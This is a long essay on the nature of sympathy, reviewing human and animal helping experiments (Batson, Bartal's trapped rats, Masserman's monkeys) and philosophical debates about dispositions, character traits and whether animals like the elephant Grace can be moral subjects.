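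Blair used the mechanism to explain how children learn that hurting others is wrong. Each time a child makes someone cry, the child feels the unpleasant urge to withdraw, and eventually the thought of hitting someone is enough to produce it. This would explain why young children usually think that a teacher's permission makes it fine to talk in class but not to hit someone.

If so, people without a working mechanism should have trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart. Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders. The psychopaths did fail to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but, contrary to Blair's expectation, they said that both kinds of act would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to show the staff how much they had reformed. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining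 why an act was wrong.

A second study, from 1997, tested the mechanism more directly. Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 other offenders and measured their skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat. The psychopaths responded less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures, which suggests that they were not simply unemotional.

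Later work has weakened both results. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told 109 offenders how many acts on a list were moral violations, which removed the incentive to call everything wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts. Dawel and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of how well people with psychopathic traits recognise emotions, and found difficulties with several emotions, not only fear and sadness. The impairment in psychopathy may therefore be broader than a fault in one mechanism for responding to distress.

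Even if Blair is right, he has explained only part of sympathy. His account would explain why an attacker stops when his victim cries, but not why he would go on to help the victim. Nor would it explain why the elephant Grace ran towards a distressed animal that she had not hurt.

### Giving the helper a way out

Batson designed an experiment to find out whether people who help are concerned about the other person or want to relieve their own distress. He was testing the "empathy-altruism hypothesis", which he defines in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) as the claim that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to improve that person's welfare.

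His design relies on the fact that people can relieve their own distress by leaving as well as by helping. If leaving is easy, someone who mainly wants relief should leave, whereas someone concerned about the other person has a reason to stay, because leaving will not end that person's suffering.

Batson and colleagues published the best-known version in 1981. Forty-four female students each watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. The experimenters told half the students that they would have to watch only the first two rounds of shocks (easy escape), and the other half that they would have to watch them all (difficult escape). They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers that were either much like the student's own or very different, since people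 tend to feel more for someone who resembles them. After the second round Elaine was visibly suffering, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would be willing to take her place. These are the percentages who agreed, with 11 students in each group:

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

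Most students with low empathy helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but few helped when they could leave, which fits a desire for relief. Most students with high empathy helped even when they could leave. A group of eleven is small, but Batson found a similar pattern in later studies with other victims and other ways of raising empathy.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed a rival explanation: empathy may make people sad, and they may help because helping cheers them up, while leaving does not. In a 1987 experiment, he and his colleagues gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. As he predicted, participants with high empathy helped less when they had been told this. Batson's group replied with experiments in which people with high empathy still helped when they expected their mood to improve even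 if they didn't help. Cialdini later argued that we help people who resemble us because we see something of ourselves in them. That would be a particular problem for the Elaine experiment, which used similarity to raise empathy.

Another objection is that someone who leaves the room can still remember what they saw. In 2009 Stocks, Lishner and Decker led some participants to expect they would soon forget about the person in need. Participants with high empathy were still willing to help. By then Batson thought the evidence for altruistic motives was quite strong, but he listed the causes of empathic concern among the open questions.

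### Nichols's Concern Mechanism

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in a 2001 article and in his book *Sentimental Rules* (2004) that emotional contagion and perspective-taking are both the wrong starting point for answering this question.

Results like Batson's show that emotional contagion can't explain sympathy. If I had only caught your distress, walking away should end it. Something must keep me concerned about you once I can no longer see or hear you, and Nichols thinks it is the belief that you are in distress.

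Perspective-taking, on the other hand, is more than sympathy requires. Toddlers comfort others well before they are good at imagining other points of view. The psychologist Martin Hoffman described a boy of about one who saw a friend crying and fetched his own mother to comfort him, although the friend's mother was there too. The boy seems to have known that his friend was upset and wanted to help, without understanding whose mother would help. Nichols also draws on Blair's studies. Autistic children often find it hard to work out what others are thinking, but in one of these studies their skin conductance rose when they saw people in distress. Psychopaths did well on a test of understanding other minds, yet seem to lack concern. So a person can have either concern for others or skill at perspective-taking with little of the other.

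Nichols therefore proposed a "Concern Mechanism". Its input is a representation that someone else is in distress, which requires only a minimal understanding of minds. Its output is an emotion that motivates helping. Nichols left open whether this is a special feeling of concern for the other or a distress of one's own that the thought of the other's distress keeps going. (Susana Monsó has since described a still less demanding kind of moral empathy, for animals that cannot think about others' minds at all.)

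De Waal and Preston have a possible reply to this argument from separate capacities. According to Bownds (2017), who summarises a later review of theirs, they accept that emotional and cognitive empathy are separable in the brain, but hold that every form of empathy at least begins by activating one's own representations of the other's state. Nichols could accept this account of how the input arises. He would deny only that a matching feeling makes us help.

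Nichols's account of the Concern Mechanism explains more about helping than the other models do, but it describes less of the process. He infers that something must turn a belief about distress into a motive, and he names it without saying how it works. Saying that a psychopath is unmoved because his Concern Mechanism is faulty adds little to saying that he is unmoved. The mechanism also does not easily explain why an adult would run to save Hume's sleeper, who is not in distress. The adult must be responding to something more than a representation of present distress.

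### Monkeys that went hungry

Grace stayed with Eleanor when she could have left with her own family, which is something like Batson's easy-escape condition. But this is only one case, and no one can say whether leaving would have relieved Grace's distress, so we need experiments to learn more.

The best-known early experiment, which Jules Masserman and colleagues published in 1964, offered no such escape. They trained rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food, one of which delivered twice as much as the other. Then they wired the chain that delivered more so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in plain view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it halved their food. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to go hungry if they had received shocks themselves, or if they knew the other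 monkey.

The monkeys could not leave, so they could avoid the sight of the other monkey only by avoiding the chain, and de Waal accepts that they may have been doing no more than that. Their situation resembles Batson's difficult-escape condition, in which students with low empathy also helped quite often. The experiment also fits Blair's mechanism, since the monkeys only had to refrain from doing something. It counts against the explanation that the monkeys simply disliked the noise, because seeing the other monkey had more effect than hearing it.

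### Trapped rats and soaked rats

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) tested whether rats would free a trapped companion. For an hour a day over 12 days, they shut one rat in a narrow plastic tube with a door that opened only from the outside, and left its cagemate free in the surrounding arena. Nobody taught the free rats how to open the door, but 23 of the 30 with a trapped cagemate learned to open it and did so regularly, compared with 5 of 40 in the control groups, which had, for example, an empty tube or one holding a toy rat. The rats with trapped cagemates opened the door sooner with practice.

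In another test, the free rats found two tubes, one with a trapped cagemate and the other with five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly, and left an average of one and a half chips for the other rat. *Animal empathy reconsidered* uses a simplified version as a test case, in which a hungry rat frees her cagemate before going for the chocolate. The original result is more modest, since the rats seemed to value freeing a companion about as much as chocolate.

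Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015) put one rat in a pool of shallow water, which rats dislike, and gave another rat a door it could open to let the first one out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rats that had been in the pool themselves learned to open the door faster. When Sato's team added a second door with a treat behind it, rats let their companion out first in roughly 50 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the condition.

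One simpler explanation critics have suggested is that the free rat wants to stop an unpleasant noise. In the 1960s, Lavery and Foley found that rats would press a bar to turn off recorded squeals, but pressed even more to turn off white noise. Noise probably does not explain the 2011 result, though, because Bartal's team detected alarm calls in only about 13 percent of sessions with a trapped rat.

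The more serious rival explanation is that the free rat wants company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) found that rats opened the door increasingly quickly when this let them meet the trapped rat, but increasingly slowly when it released the trapped rat into a separate compartment. Silberberg's collaborator Hachiga and others later reported that rats enter restraining tubes voluntarily, so the trapped rats may have been less distressed than they appeared.

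One reply is that Bartal's rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat could leave only into a separate arena, although Silberberg's group objected that the rats had learned to open it when doing so did lead to contact. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* cites a control from the soaked-rat study as stronger evidence. In that control, Sato's team left the pool empty, and rats did not open the door to the dry companion on the other side, though they had as much company to gain as before. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught all the rats to open the door. The rats still opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty tube. This rules out play with the door as the whole explanation, but not a wish for company.

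*The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* points out that rats free familiar companions from the tube more readily than strangers. In a 2014 study, Bartal's group found that rats would free strangers of their own strain but not of a strain they had never lived with. Rats raised entirely among another strain freed members of that strain but not strangers of their own. Hume would have expected familiarity to matter, but he put resemblance first. For these rats, experience with a strain mattered more than resemblance to it, which they had no way of seeing.

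### Drugs that stop the helping

If a rat helps because of how it feels, a drug that dulls the feeling should stop it from helping. In a 2016 paper on anxiolytic treatment, Bartal's group gave rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. These rats freed a trapped cagemate less often than untreated rats, but they still opened a tube containing chocolate, so they were not too sleepy or confused to work the door. The researchers argued that this also counts against the explanation that rats free cagemates because they want company, since the drugged rats could still have opened the door for that reason.

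This is good evidence that rats have to be upset to help. But it does not show that they are concerned about the other rat, because someone who helps only to relieve his own distress should also stop helping once a drug has relieved it. We would expect the same result from Batson's low-empathy students if they had taken a sedative before watching Elaine.

In the same study, the researchers also measured how much corticosterone, a stress hormone, each rat produced when it first encountered a trapped cagemate. The rats with the largest responses later helped least. This is harder to explain as an attempt to relieve their own distress, because the most distressed rats should have had the most reason to open the door. Perhaps they were too agitated to learn how. Together with the midazolam result, this suggests that rats help most when they are somewhat upset but not overwhelmed, which is close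 to what Hume says about the rack.

Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, console a recently stressed partner by grooming it. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) found that the voles stopped doing this after being injected with a drug that blocked oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in one part of the brain. This suggests that consolation depends on attachment as well as on arousal.

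Batson tests whether helpers are only seeking relief from their own distress by giving them a way to escape. Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues (2019) added to Bartal's arena a dark compartment where the free rat could get away from the bright light and from its trapped cagemate. All but one of the rats with this option still learned to open the door, but they took longer than rats that could not get away. The delay suggests that some of them were partly seeking relief, or simply that they liked the dark. Nearly all of them still came back to open the door, which is some evidence that relief was not their only motive.

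### Ants, and what would count as evidence

Ants also rescue one another. When Elise Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) tied down an ant with a nylon thread and half buried it in sand, its nestmates dug it out and bit at the thread. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of such behaviour, calls this "strikingly similar" to how Bartal's rats dug and bit at the tube. Few people think the ants were concerned for one another. They ignored an anaesthetised nestmate, which suggests that they were responding to a chemical signal from the trapped ant.

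In *Pro-sociality without Empathy* (2012), Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the two experiments and asked why researchers had used empathy to explain such similar behaviour in rats but not in ants. In their view, evidence of empathy would have to show that the rescuer represents the other's emotional state and aims to improve it. The midazolam result meets part of this challenge, since it shows that the rats' help depends on something like emotion, but it does not show what the rats represent or aim at.

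In 2025 Li Zhang's group at the University of Southern California reported that mice respond intensely to an unconscious companion. They sniff it, groom it, bite its mouth and pull out its tongue, which can clear its airway, and they do this more for familiar mice than for strangers. An unconscious mouse makes no noise and shows no distress for another mouse to catch, so contagion is an unlikely explanation. Nichols's mechanism would have no input either, unless the mice take an unconscious companion to be in distress. They may have an inborn response to companions that do not move.

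Reviewers still disagree about how to interpret the animal evidence. The review of Norway rats describes a wish for company as an unlikely explanation for their helping, but concludes only that the helping "might be based on empathic concerns". The August 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 review by Bartal for the claim that rats have at least a minimal form of empathy and concern, but also refers readers to other interpretations. It also cautions that consolation may sometimes serve to maintain alliances.

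The disagreement is partly about which model to use. By Preston and de Waal's broad definition, a rat that becomes upset because its cagemate is upset has empathy, and the midazolam study comes close to showing that this happens. By the standard of Vasconcelos and colleagues, or on Nichols's model, the rat must also register that its cagemate is the one in distress, and no experiment has clearly shown that it does.

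## How a trait depends on the mechanism beneath it

If a chimpanzee has consoled others more often than its companions have for ten years, some mechanism inside it presumably causes this. The trait and the mechanism would be competing explanations only if one of them left nothing for the other to explain. Philosophers have debated for decades whether this happens, mostly using the example of a fragile glass.

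### Why a glass is fragile

A fragile glass breaks easily when something strikes it. But McKitrick (1999) points out in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* that a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. So it is not obvious what we are saying about a glass in a cupboard when we call it fragile.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that when we say something has a disposition, we are only saying what it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) counts him among the supporters of the "simple conditional analysis", on which something is disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* came about. Many dispositions need a long list of such conditionals. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone dropped it, and also if someone twisted it. According to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ryle denied that having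 a disposition means being in a particular state. For him, a vase's brittleness is the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. On this view, a woman is sympathetic if she would stop for a fallen cyclist, sit up with a sick neighbour, and so on, whatever goes on inside her when she does these things.

But the conditional can be true of something that lacks the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but it is dead until the device acts. Similarly, a callous man might wear a watch that detects when anyone nearby is in trouble and gives him a drug that makes him compassionate until the trouble is over. He would always help, but he is callous until the watch gives him the drug.

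Something can also have a disposition when the conditional associated with it is false. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, even though it would survive a blow. The seminarians who hurried past the groaning man and arrived upset may have been somewhat similar, in that they were disposed to sympathy but their hurry kept them from acting on it.

Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by arguing that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. The problem with this defence is that it allows two glasses that are exactly alike inside to have different dispositions because one of them is packed.

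The philosopher David Armstrong held that a disposition is an inner state. Fragility is by definition whatever makes a thing break easily. The bonding of a glass's molecules makes the glass break easily, so that bonding is its fragility. On this view, the sympathetic disposition of Grace, the elephant who tried to lift Eleanor, would be whatever in her turns signs of distress into concern and help. More precisely, it would be the lasting structure that makes this process possible, because the process itself starts and stops.

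Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold that every disposition has a causal basis but is distinct from it. They define the basis as the property that, together with the trigger, is enough to cause the response. For a disposition that shows itself only some of the time, such as a disposition to help, the basis has to be enough to give the response the right probability.

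Their argument that there must be a basis assumes that causes fully determine effects. If someone strikes the glass, it is settled in advance whether it will break. If it will not, it isn't fragile. If it will, something about the glass must be enough, together with the blow, to break it, and that is the basis.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that a disposition is distinct from its basis because different fragile things have different bases. Some have an irregular atomic structure and others have weak bonds between their molecules. Fragility cannot be identical with both, because then the two bases would be identical with each other. Prior and Jackson later proposed that fragility is the property of having some basis or other that makes a thing break easily when struck. On this view, an elephant and a dog could both be sympathetic even if quite different processes made them so.

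Stephen Mumford takes a position in between. He holds that a particular glass's fragility is the bonding in that glass, although fragility in general is not bonding in general. On this view, Grace's sympathy could be one process and a dog's sympathy a different one.

The third thesis of Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, that dispositions cause nothing, is more worrying for anyone who explains behaviour by character. They argue that when something fragile breaks, the basis of its fragility is enough to cause the breaking, so the fragility, which is distinct from that basis, causes nothing. A character in a Molière play says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and "Grace helped because she is compassionate" may explain as little.

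One reply is that an event can have more than one sufficient cause. When a large rock breaks a window, each half of the rock might have been enough. Even if the basis is the only cause, though, the explanation by character still tells us something. If a glass broke because it was fragile, we know breaking it did not take a sledgehammer. If Grace helped because she is compassionate, we know the cause was something lasting in her that would probably move her again, and not, for example, Eleanor's fall on the path to the river.

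### Traits with the process built in

Psychologists have tried to link traits to processes in testable ways. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) started from observations of children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded what the child did in five kinds of situation: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them, or made them sit out an activity.

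The researchers compared each child's verbal aggression with what was normal in each situation. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly. Two such children could insult others equally often over a summer but be very different to live with, because they would do it in different situations.

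A child's profile in one set of observations tended to resemble the same child's profile in another set, which would not happen if these differences were only noise. The average correlation between the two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. All four were statistically significant, but prosocial talk, the closest of the four to sympathy, had the least stable profile. The camp data are therefore stronger evidence of "if this situation, then that behaviour" patterns in verbal aggression than in prosocial talk.

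These patterns disappear when researchers average someone's behaviour over many occasions, which is the usual way to make a trait predictive. Mischel and Shoda compare this to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would not learn what makes the weather change.

Their theory treats personality as a network. Its units include a person's ways of interpreting situations, expectations, feelings, goals, and plans for acting. Features of a situation activate some units, which activate or inhibit others, until the person does something. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. For example, one boy who sees a girl crying might think she is hurt, which worries him and makes him think of fetching an adult. Another boy might think she is pretending, which irritates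 him.

The same network can produce both kindness and cruelty. Mischel and Shoda describe men who are very sensitive to rejection. Such a man may threaten a partner who pays attention to someone else, but be unusually tender with a new partner or one who is about to leave. Both behaviours come from the same lasting organisation of thoughts and feelings, so neither shows the real man more than the other.

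A computer simulation of 100 people in 15 situations showed that a network could produce stable behaviour. The simulated people differed only in the connections between their units and in how strongly each feature of a situation activated those units. Most had fairly stable if-then profiles, meaning that how much they showed a behaviour depended on the situation in a consistent way. Some also showed more of the behaviour overall than others, although no unit in the program represented a general tendency towards it. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could console others more than its peers do for years without any single part of its mind being its sympathy.

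Mischel and Shoda define a disposition by the processing structure that generates a person's profile, so they think psychologists do not have to choose between studying dispositions and processes. Their view is closer to Armstrong's than to Ryle's, although the structure consists of thoughts and feelings, not particular parts of the brain.

Nancy Snow's *Virtue as Social Intelligence* uses their theory to defend virtue against the situationists. Snow argues that the situationists' experiments compare situations that are objectively similar, when they should compare situations that mean the same thing to the person. She argues that people compared this way are consistent enough to have lasting traits, and that some of these traits are virtues. One seminarian may have seen the man in the doorway as someone in need, and another as a drunk to keep away from. The second might still be reliably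 kind to people he sees as needing help.

This defence works only if we can find out what a situation means to someone without looking at whether he helped. Otherwise we could excuse every failure by saying that he must have seen things differently. At the summer camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe campers they knew, and noted which situations they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Elephants can't be interviewed, so observers must infer how one elephant sees another's fall from signs such as calls and streaming glands, which do not clearly separate "she is in trouble" from "this is frightening".

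*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) divides a trait into two separate parts, one descriptive and one explanatory. The descriptive part is a distribution of momentary states. Suppose a woman rates how sympathetically she is behaving, from 1 to 7, every few hours for a month. If she is very sympathetic, she will still have some 2s, but she will have more 5s and 6s than most people. The distribution describes both her average and how much she varies. The explanatory part consists of the mechanisms that produce these states, such as her goals and how she interprets what is happening.

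Fleeson and Jayawickreme designed the theory for the "Big Five", the broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, that many psychologists use to describe personality. In a later paper on whether the theory works for virtue, they claim growing support for it only as an account of ordinary personality traits. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a daily diary study, extends the theory to strengths of character but notes that psychologists still disagree about what an average of momentary states captures.

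Treating the two parts as separate makes it easy to ask whether the same descriptive part could have different explanations.

### Two helpers with nearly the same record

In this invented example, agent A helps others to end its own distress, and agent B helps out of concern for them. As in Batson's experiments, they behave differently when they can easily leave. Both help with probability 0.8 when escape is hard. When it is easy, B still helps with probability 0.8, but A usually leaves and helps with probability 0.2.

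How often each of them helps overall depends on where they live:

| | Agent A (relief) | Agent B (concern) |
|---|---|---|
| Escape is hard | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Escape is easy | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Overall, if 90% of cases are hard to escape | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Overall, if 90% of cases are easy to escape | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The figure of 0.74 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. More generally, if *h* is the share of cases that are hard to escape, A helps at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6*h*, and the gap between the two agents is 0.6(1 − *h*). If escape is always hard, as it was for the rhesus monkeys that went hungry, the gap is zero.

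Suppose we watch each agent 20 times in the place where most cases are hard to escape. We would expect A to help about 15 times and B about 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Watching longer would give us a more accurate estimate of A's average, which is 0.74, but we couldn't tell from that average that A's helping will drop to 0.26 if it moves somewhere where more cases are easy to escape.

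Some observations are also more useful than others for telling A from B. When escape is hard, both are equally likely to help, so we can't distinguish them by whether they do. When escape is easy, B is four times as likely as A to help, and a quarter as likely not to. We would therefore learn more from ten cases of easy escape than from any number of hard ones. In those ten cases, we would expect A to help about twice and B about eight times.

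So past behaviour can hide a difference in mechanism. The trait view can still distinguish A from B if it specifies their dispositions fully instead of averaging across situations. A helps with probability 0.8 when escape is hard and 0.2 when it is easy, which clearly differs from B's disposition. Mischel and Shoda want psychologists to record if-then profiles of this kind.

It is hard to know which conditions to include without some idea of the mechanism. We divide A's record by ease of escape, rather than by the weather or the day of the week, because we already suspect that A wants relief. From the mechanism, we can also think of conditions that nobody has tried. If A only wants its distress to stop, earplugs might work as well as a rescue, and so might dragging the victim out of earshot, but neither should satisfy B.

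But we can't tell from the mechanism alone how often an agent will help. B acts from concern, but its concern could have been so weak, or so easily overcome by fear, that B helped only one time in ten. Someone choosing a companion for a dangerous journey would want to know how often the companion helps as well as why.

### How far behaviour can reveal the mechanism

Agents with the same trait can have different mechanisms. Suppose agent C helps as often as B under all the same conditions. B's concern begins when it catches the other's distress, as in de Waal's model, while C's begins with the belief that the other is in distress, as in Nichols's. If they act, feel and judge alike, it seems reasonable to call both sympathetic, just as a wine glass and a china cup are both fragile.

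A sedative might still make B and C act differently, if it stopped B from catching distress but left C's belief and concern intact. Whether their traits would then differ depends on how finely we divide traits. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that something has a disposition if it would show the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, and that context helps determine what proportion is suitable. The helper is sedated in only a small proportion of ordinary cases, so for most purposes B and C have the same trait.

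The mechanism can also operate once and leave no trait. A landlord might evict tenants for thirty years without regret until, one evening, a tenant's cough reminds him of his dead brother. He sees how ill she is, feels sorry for her and lets her stay. The next month he is evicting people as before. His concern was real, and for that evening he had whatever produces it. He may still be disposed to pity people with that cough, but they are such a small share of the people he might pity that nobody would call him sympathetic. The field report doesn't show whether Grace was like him.

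Observing an agent under every possible condition may not be enough to tell whether it has a mechanism of the right kind. In 1981, Block gave a well-known argument for the corresponding claim about intelligence. He imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one, and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

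The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He compares it to someone who may play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, without being any good at chess, by copying each one's moves against the other.

If Aunt Bertha is kind, the machine's replies will be kind too. When someone types that their dog has died, it will print the reply that the programmers decided, perhaps years earlier, Aunt Bertha would give. The machine could say what a kind person would say to someone in trouble, whatever the trouble, but it finds its consoling replies by the same search that it uses for remarks about the weather, and no part of that search is concern for the person typing.

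No one could build Block's look-up table machine. There are about 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of them are nonsense, but an hour's conversation contains far more than twenty words, so the table would still be too large to build. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because it is about what intelligence is, not how to detect it. So when we watch elephants, we can ignore the possibility that a look-up table produces their behavior, but we still cannot define sympathy purely by what an agent would do.

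We can reach this conclusion about sympathy without such a strange machine. Block notes that someone with an overwhelming desire to seem in pain could pretend perfectly, but that it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. Sympathy is more like pain in this respect. A man who wanted above all to seem sympathetic, and who never dropped the pretence because he thought someone might be watching, could do everything a sympathetic man would do.

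These examples refute only a purely behavioural account of the trait. On Rowlands's definition, a virtue also includes emotions and judgments, and neither the machine nor the pretender has the right ones. Someone who thinks of sympathy as a trait can therefore agree that both lack it, but only by including part of the inner process in her description of the trait.

Block thinks a being could be intelligent without having the same mechanism as humans. If we met Martians who traded with us, made films we enjoyed and wrote for our journals, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. His argument rules out some processes without requiring any particular one. Likewise, we can deny that a table of replies is sympathetic without insisting that an elephant's concern arise in the same way as ours. Block admits that he cannot say exactly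 what his machine lacks. We can say a little more about sympathy, since the process must involve concern for the other.

### The word and the worth

Part of the remaining question is what the word "sympathy" refers to. On Armstrong's view, it names the inner state that produces sympathetic responses, so it could name different states in elephants and in people. On the view of Prior and Jackson, it names the property of having some such state, which elephants and people could share. Ordinary usage does not settle this, since people use the word for both traits and episodes. Researchers can use either sense without contradicting each other if they make clear which they mean.

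The question of moral worth is harder to settle by agreeing on definitions. Suppose A lives where nobody can get away, so it helps exactly as often as B. Most people would still think better of B's help, because B acts for the other's sake and A for its own. Only this difference in their motives seems able to justify that judgment.

When the landlord lets his tenant stay because he feels sorry for her, his act seems as good as B's would be in his place, though B has a sympathetic character and he doesn't. If so, the worth of an act depends on the concern behind it, and a lasting trait makes the agent better but not the act.

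Aristotle would disagree, because the landlord's act did not come from a firm character. Someone who sides with Aristotle can accept everything Mischel and Shoda say about how processes produce traits and still think the landlord's act was worth less than B's, because the landlord would not have done the same for the next tenant.

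## Acting from sympathy without being responsible

Nobody could fairly have blamed the elephant Grace if she had walked away from Eleanor, though people could fairly have blamed the landlord, a morally responsible adult, if he had evicted his sick tenant. Rowlands argues that Grace may still have had a moral reason for staying. He claims only that nothing about moral reasons prevents an elephant from acting on one, and he leaves the question of what actually moved her to scientists.

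Nicolas Delon reconstructs the argument in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*. A slightly simplified version goes like this:

1. A being that sometimes acts for moral reasons is a moral subject.
2. An emotion can be a moral reason if it is morally laden, which means that whether it is fitting depends on a moral claim.
3. Some animals have morally laden emotions, such as distress at another's suffering.
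4. These emotions sometimes move them to act.
5. So some animals are moral subjects.

Scientists can investigate whether animals have emotions such as sympathy and act on them. Philosophers mostly dispute whether an emotion can be a moral reason for a creature that cannot think about its reasons.

### Distress at a companion's injury

One of Rowlands's examples is a dog in Chile. After a vehicle knocked another dog unconscious on a busy highway, this dog wove through the traffic and dragged it to safety.

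Suppose the rescuing dog was distressed at its companion's injury. If the companion was only asleep, the distress was mistaken about the facts. The distress is also morally laden, like Smith's indignation at being snubbed, because it is misguided unless some moral claim is true, something like "this injury is bad". We need this claim to explain when the distress would be fitting, but the dog can feel distress without having the claim in mind.

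Read literally, the definition counts too many emotions as moral. "Torture is wrong" is true whatever anyone feels, so it is true whenever a dog's fear of a vacuum cleaner is not misguided, and that fear would then be a moral emotion. Rowlands must mean that the truth of the moral claim explains why the emotion is fitting, and does write that its truth makes sense of the emotion. This reading excludes the dog's fear, because the wrongness of torture doesn't make sense of it.

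Whether the dog's emotion is morally laden also depends on what its distress is about. Distress at being alone is fitting if being alone is bad for the dog, and distress at the smell of blood is fitting if the smell is unpleasant. Neither of these is a moral claim. Yet a dog with either emotion might drag its companion off the road just as quickly. So we can't tell from the rescue alone whether the emotion was morally laden. We also have to know something about the process that led to the rescue.

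The definition assumes that moral claims can be true. Monsó points out in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers* that this does not require moral properties to exist independently of us. Philosophers such as Simon Blackburn speak of moral truth while remaining sceptical about such properties.

### The moral module

According to Rowlands, a being is a moral subject if it is sensitive to what makes situations good or bad, if we can assess that sensitivity as correct or incorrect, and if a reliable mechanism produces it. The Chilean dog is sensitive in this way if it would not have felt such distress if its companion had been trotting beside it. Its sensitivity is correct if the things that distress it really are bad. Rowlands calls the mechanism a "moral module", though he does not insist that it be a module in the technical sense, which is a part of the mind whose workings the rest of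 the mind cannot inspect or influence.

He uses two characters to explain why he wants a mechanism. Myshkin, modelled on Dostoevsky's prince, hates to see others suffer and enjoys seeing them happy, so he helps them. He is incapable of asking whether his feelings are appropriate or whether he should act on them. Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, asks such questions and nearly always answers them correctly. In each situation, Marlow concludes that Myshkin feels what he should feel and does what he should do.

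So there are good moral reasons for what Myshkin does, even though he does not know them. Rowlands calls these external reasons, and acknowledges that some philosophers, notably Bernard Williams, deny that any exist. A critic could still object that Myshkin gets things right only by accident. Rowlands therefore supposes that unconscious processes in Myshkin take account of the same reasons Marlow would give, and produce the matching feelings. When Myshkin sits down beside a widow, he can't say why he feels he should, but these processes have registered that she is grieving and alone. They would have produced a different feeling if she had wanted to be left in peace.

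Rowlands compares Myshkin to a man with an extreme form of blindsight. People with ordinary blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in some area, yet they guess where objects are more accurately than chance would allow. Rowlands imagines a man who has no visual experience at all, but whose eyes and brain give him reliable hunches, such as "It's a cabbage!" He can catch a ball and avoid things in his path. Rowlands thinks this man sees in his own way, and that Myshkin is likewise moral in his own way. Seeing is largely a matter of getting correct information through the eyes, so the man can plausibly be said to see. The comparison gives less support to the claim about Myshkin, because Rowlands's critics dispute whether getting the right answer through a reliable mechanism is enough for morality.

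In *Virtue Ethics and Animals*, published the same year, Rowlands asks instead whether Grace has a virtue, which he defines as a kind of character trait. A moral module is a part of the animal that produces certain emotions, whereas a virtue is a trait of the whole animal and includes what it does. An elephant might feel concern whenever another one falls but nearly always walk off with her family, because her fear of being left behind is stronger. She would have the module, and could be a moral subject because she sometimes stays, but she would not have the virtue of compassion.

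### Scrutiny and control

People can have a motive without deserving credit for acting on it. Rowlands imagines that his wife has hypnotised him so that whenever she says "Rosebud" he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire is his motive, but he deserves no praise for mopping. Most philosophers accept this for motives in general, but they think only a being that can deserve praise and blame can have moral motives.

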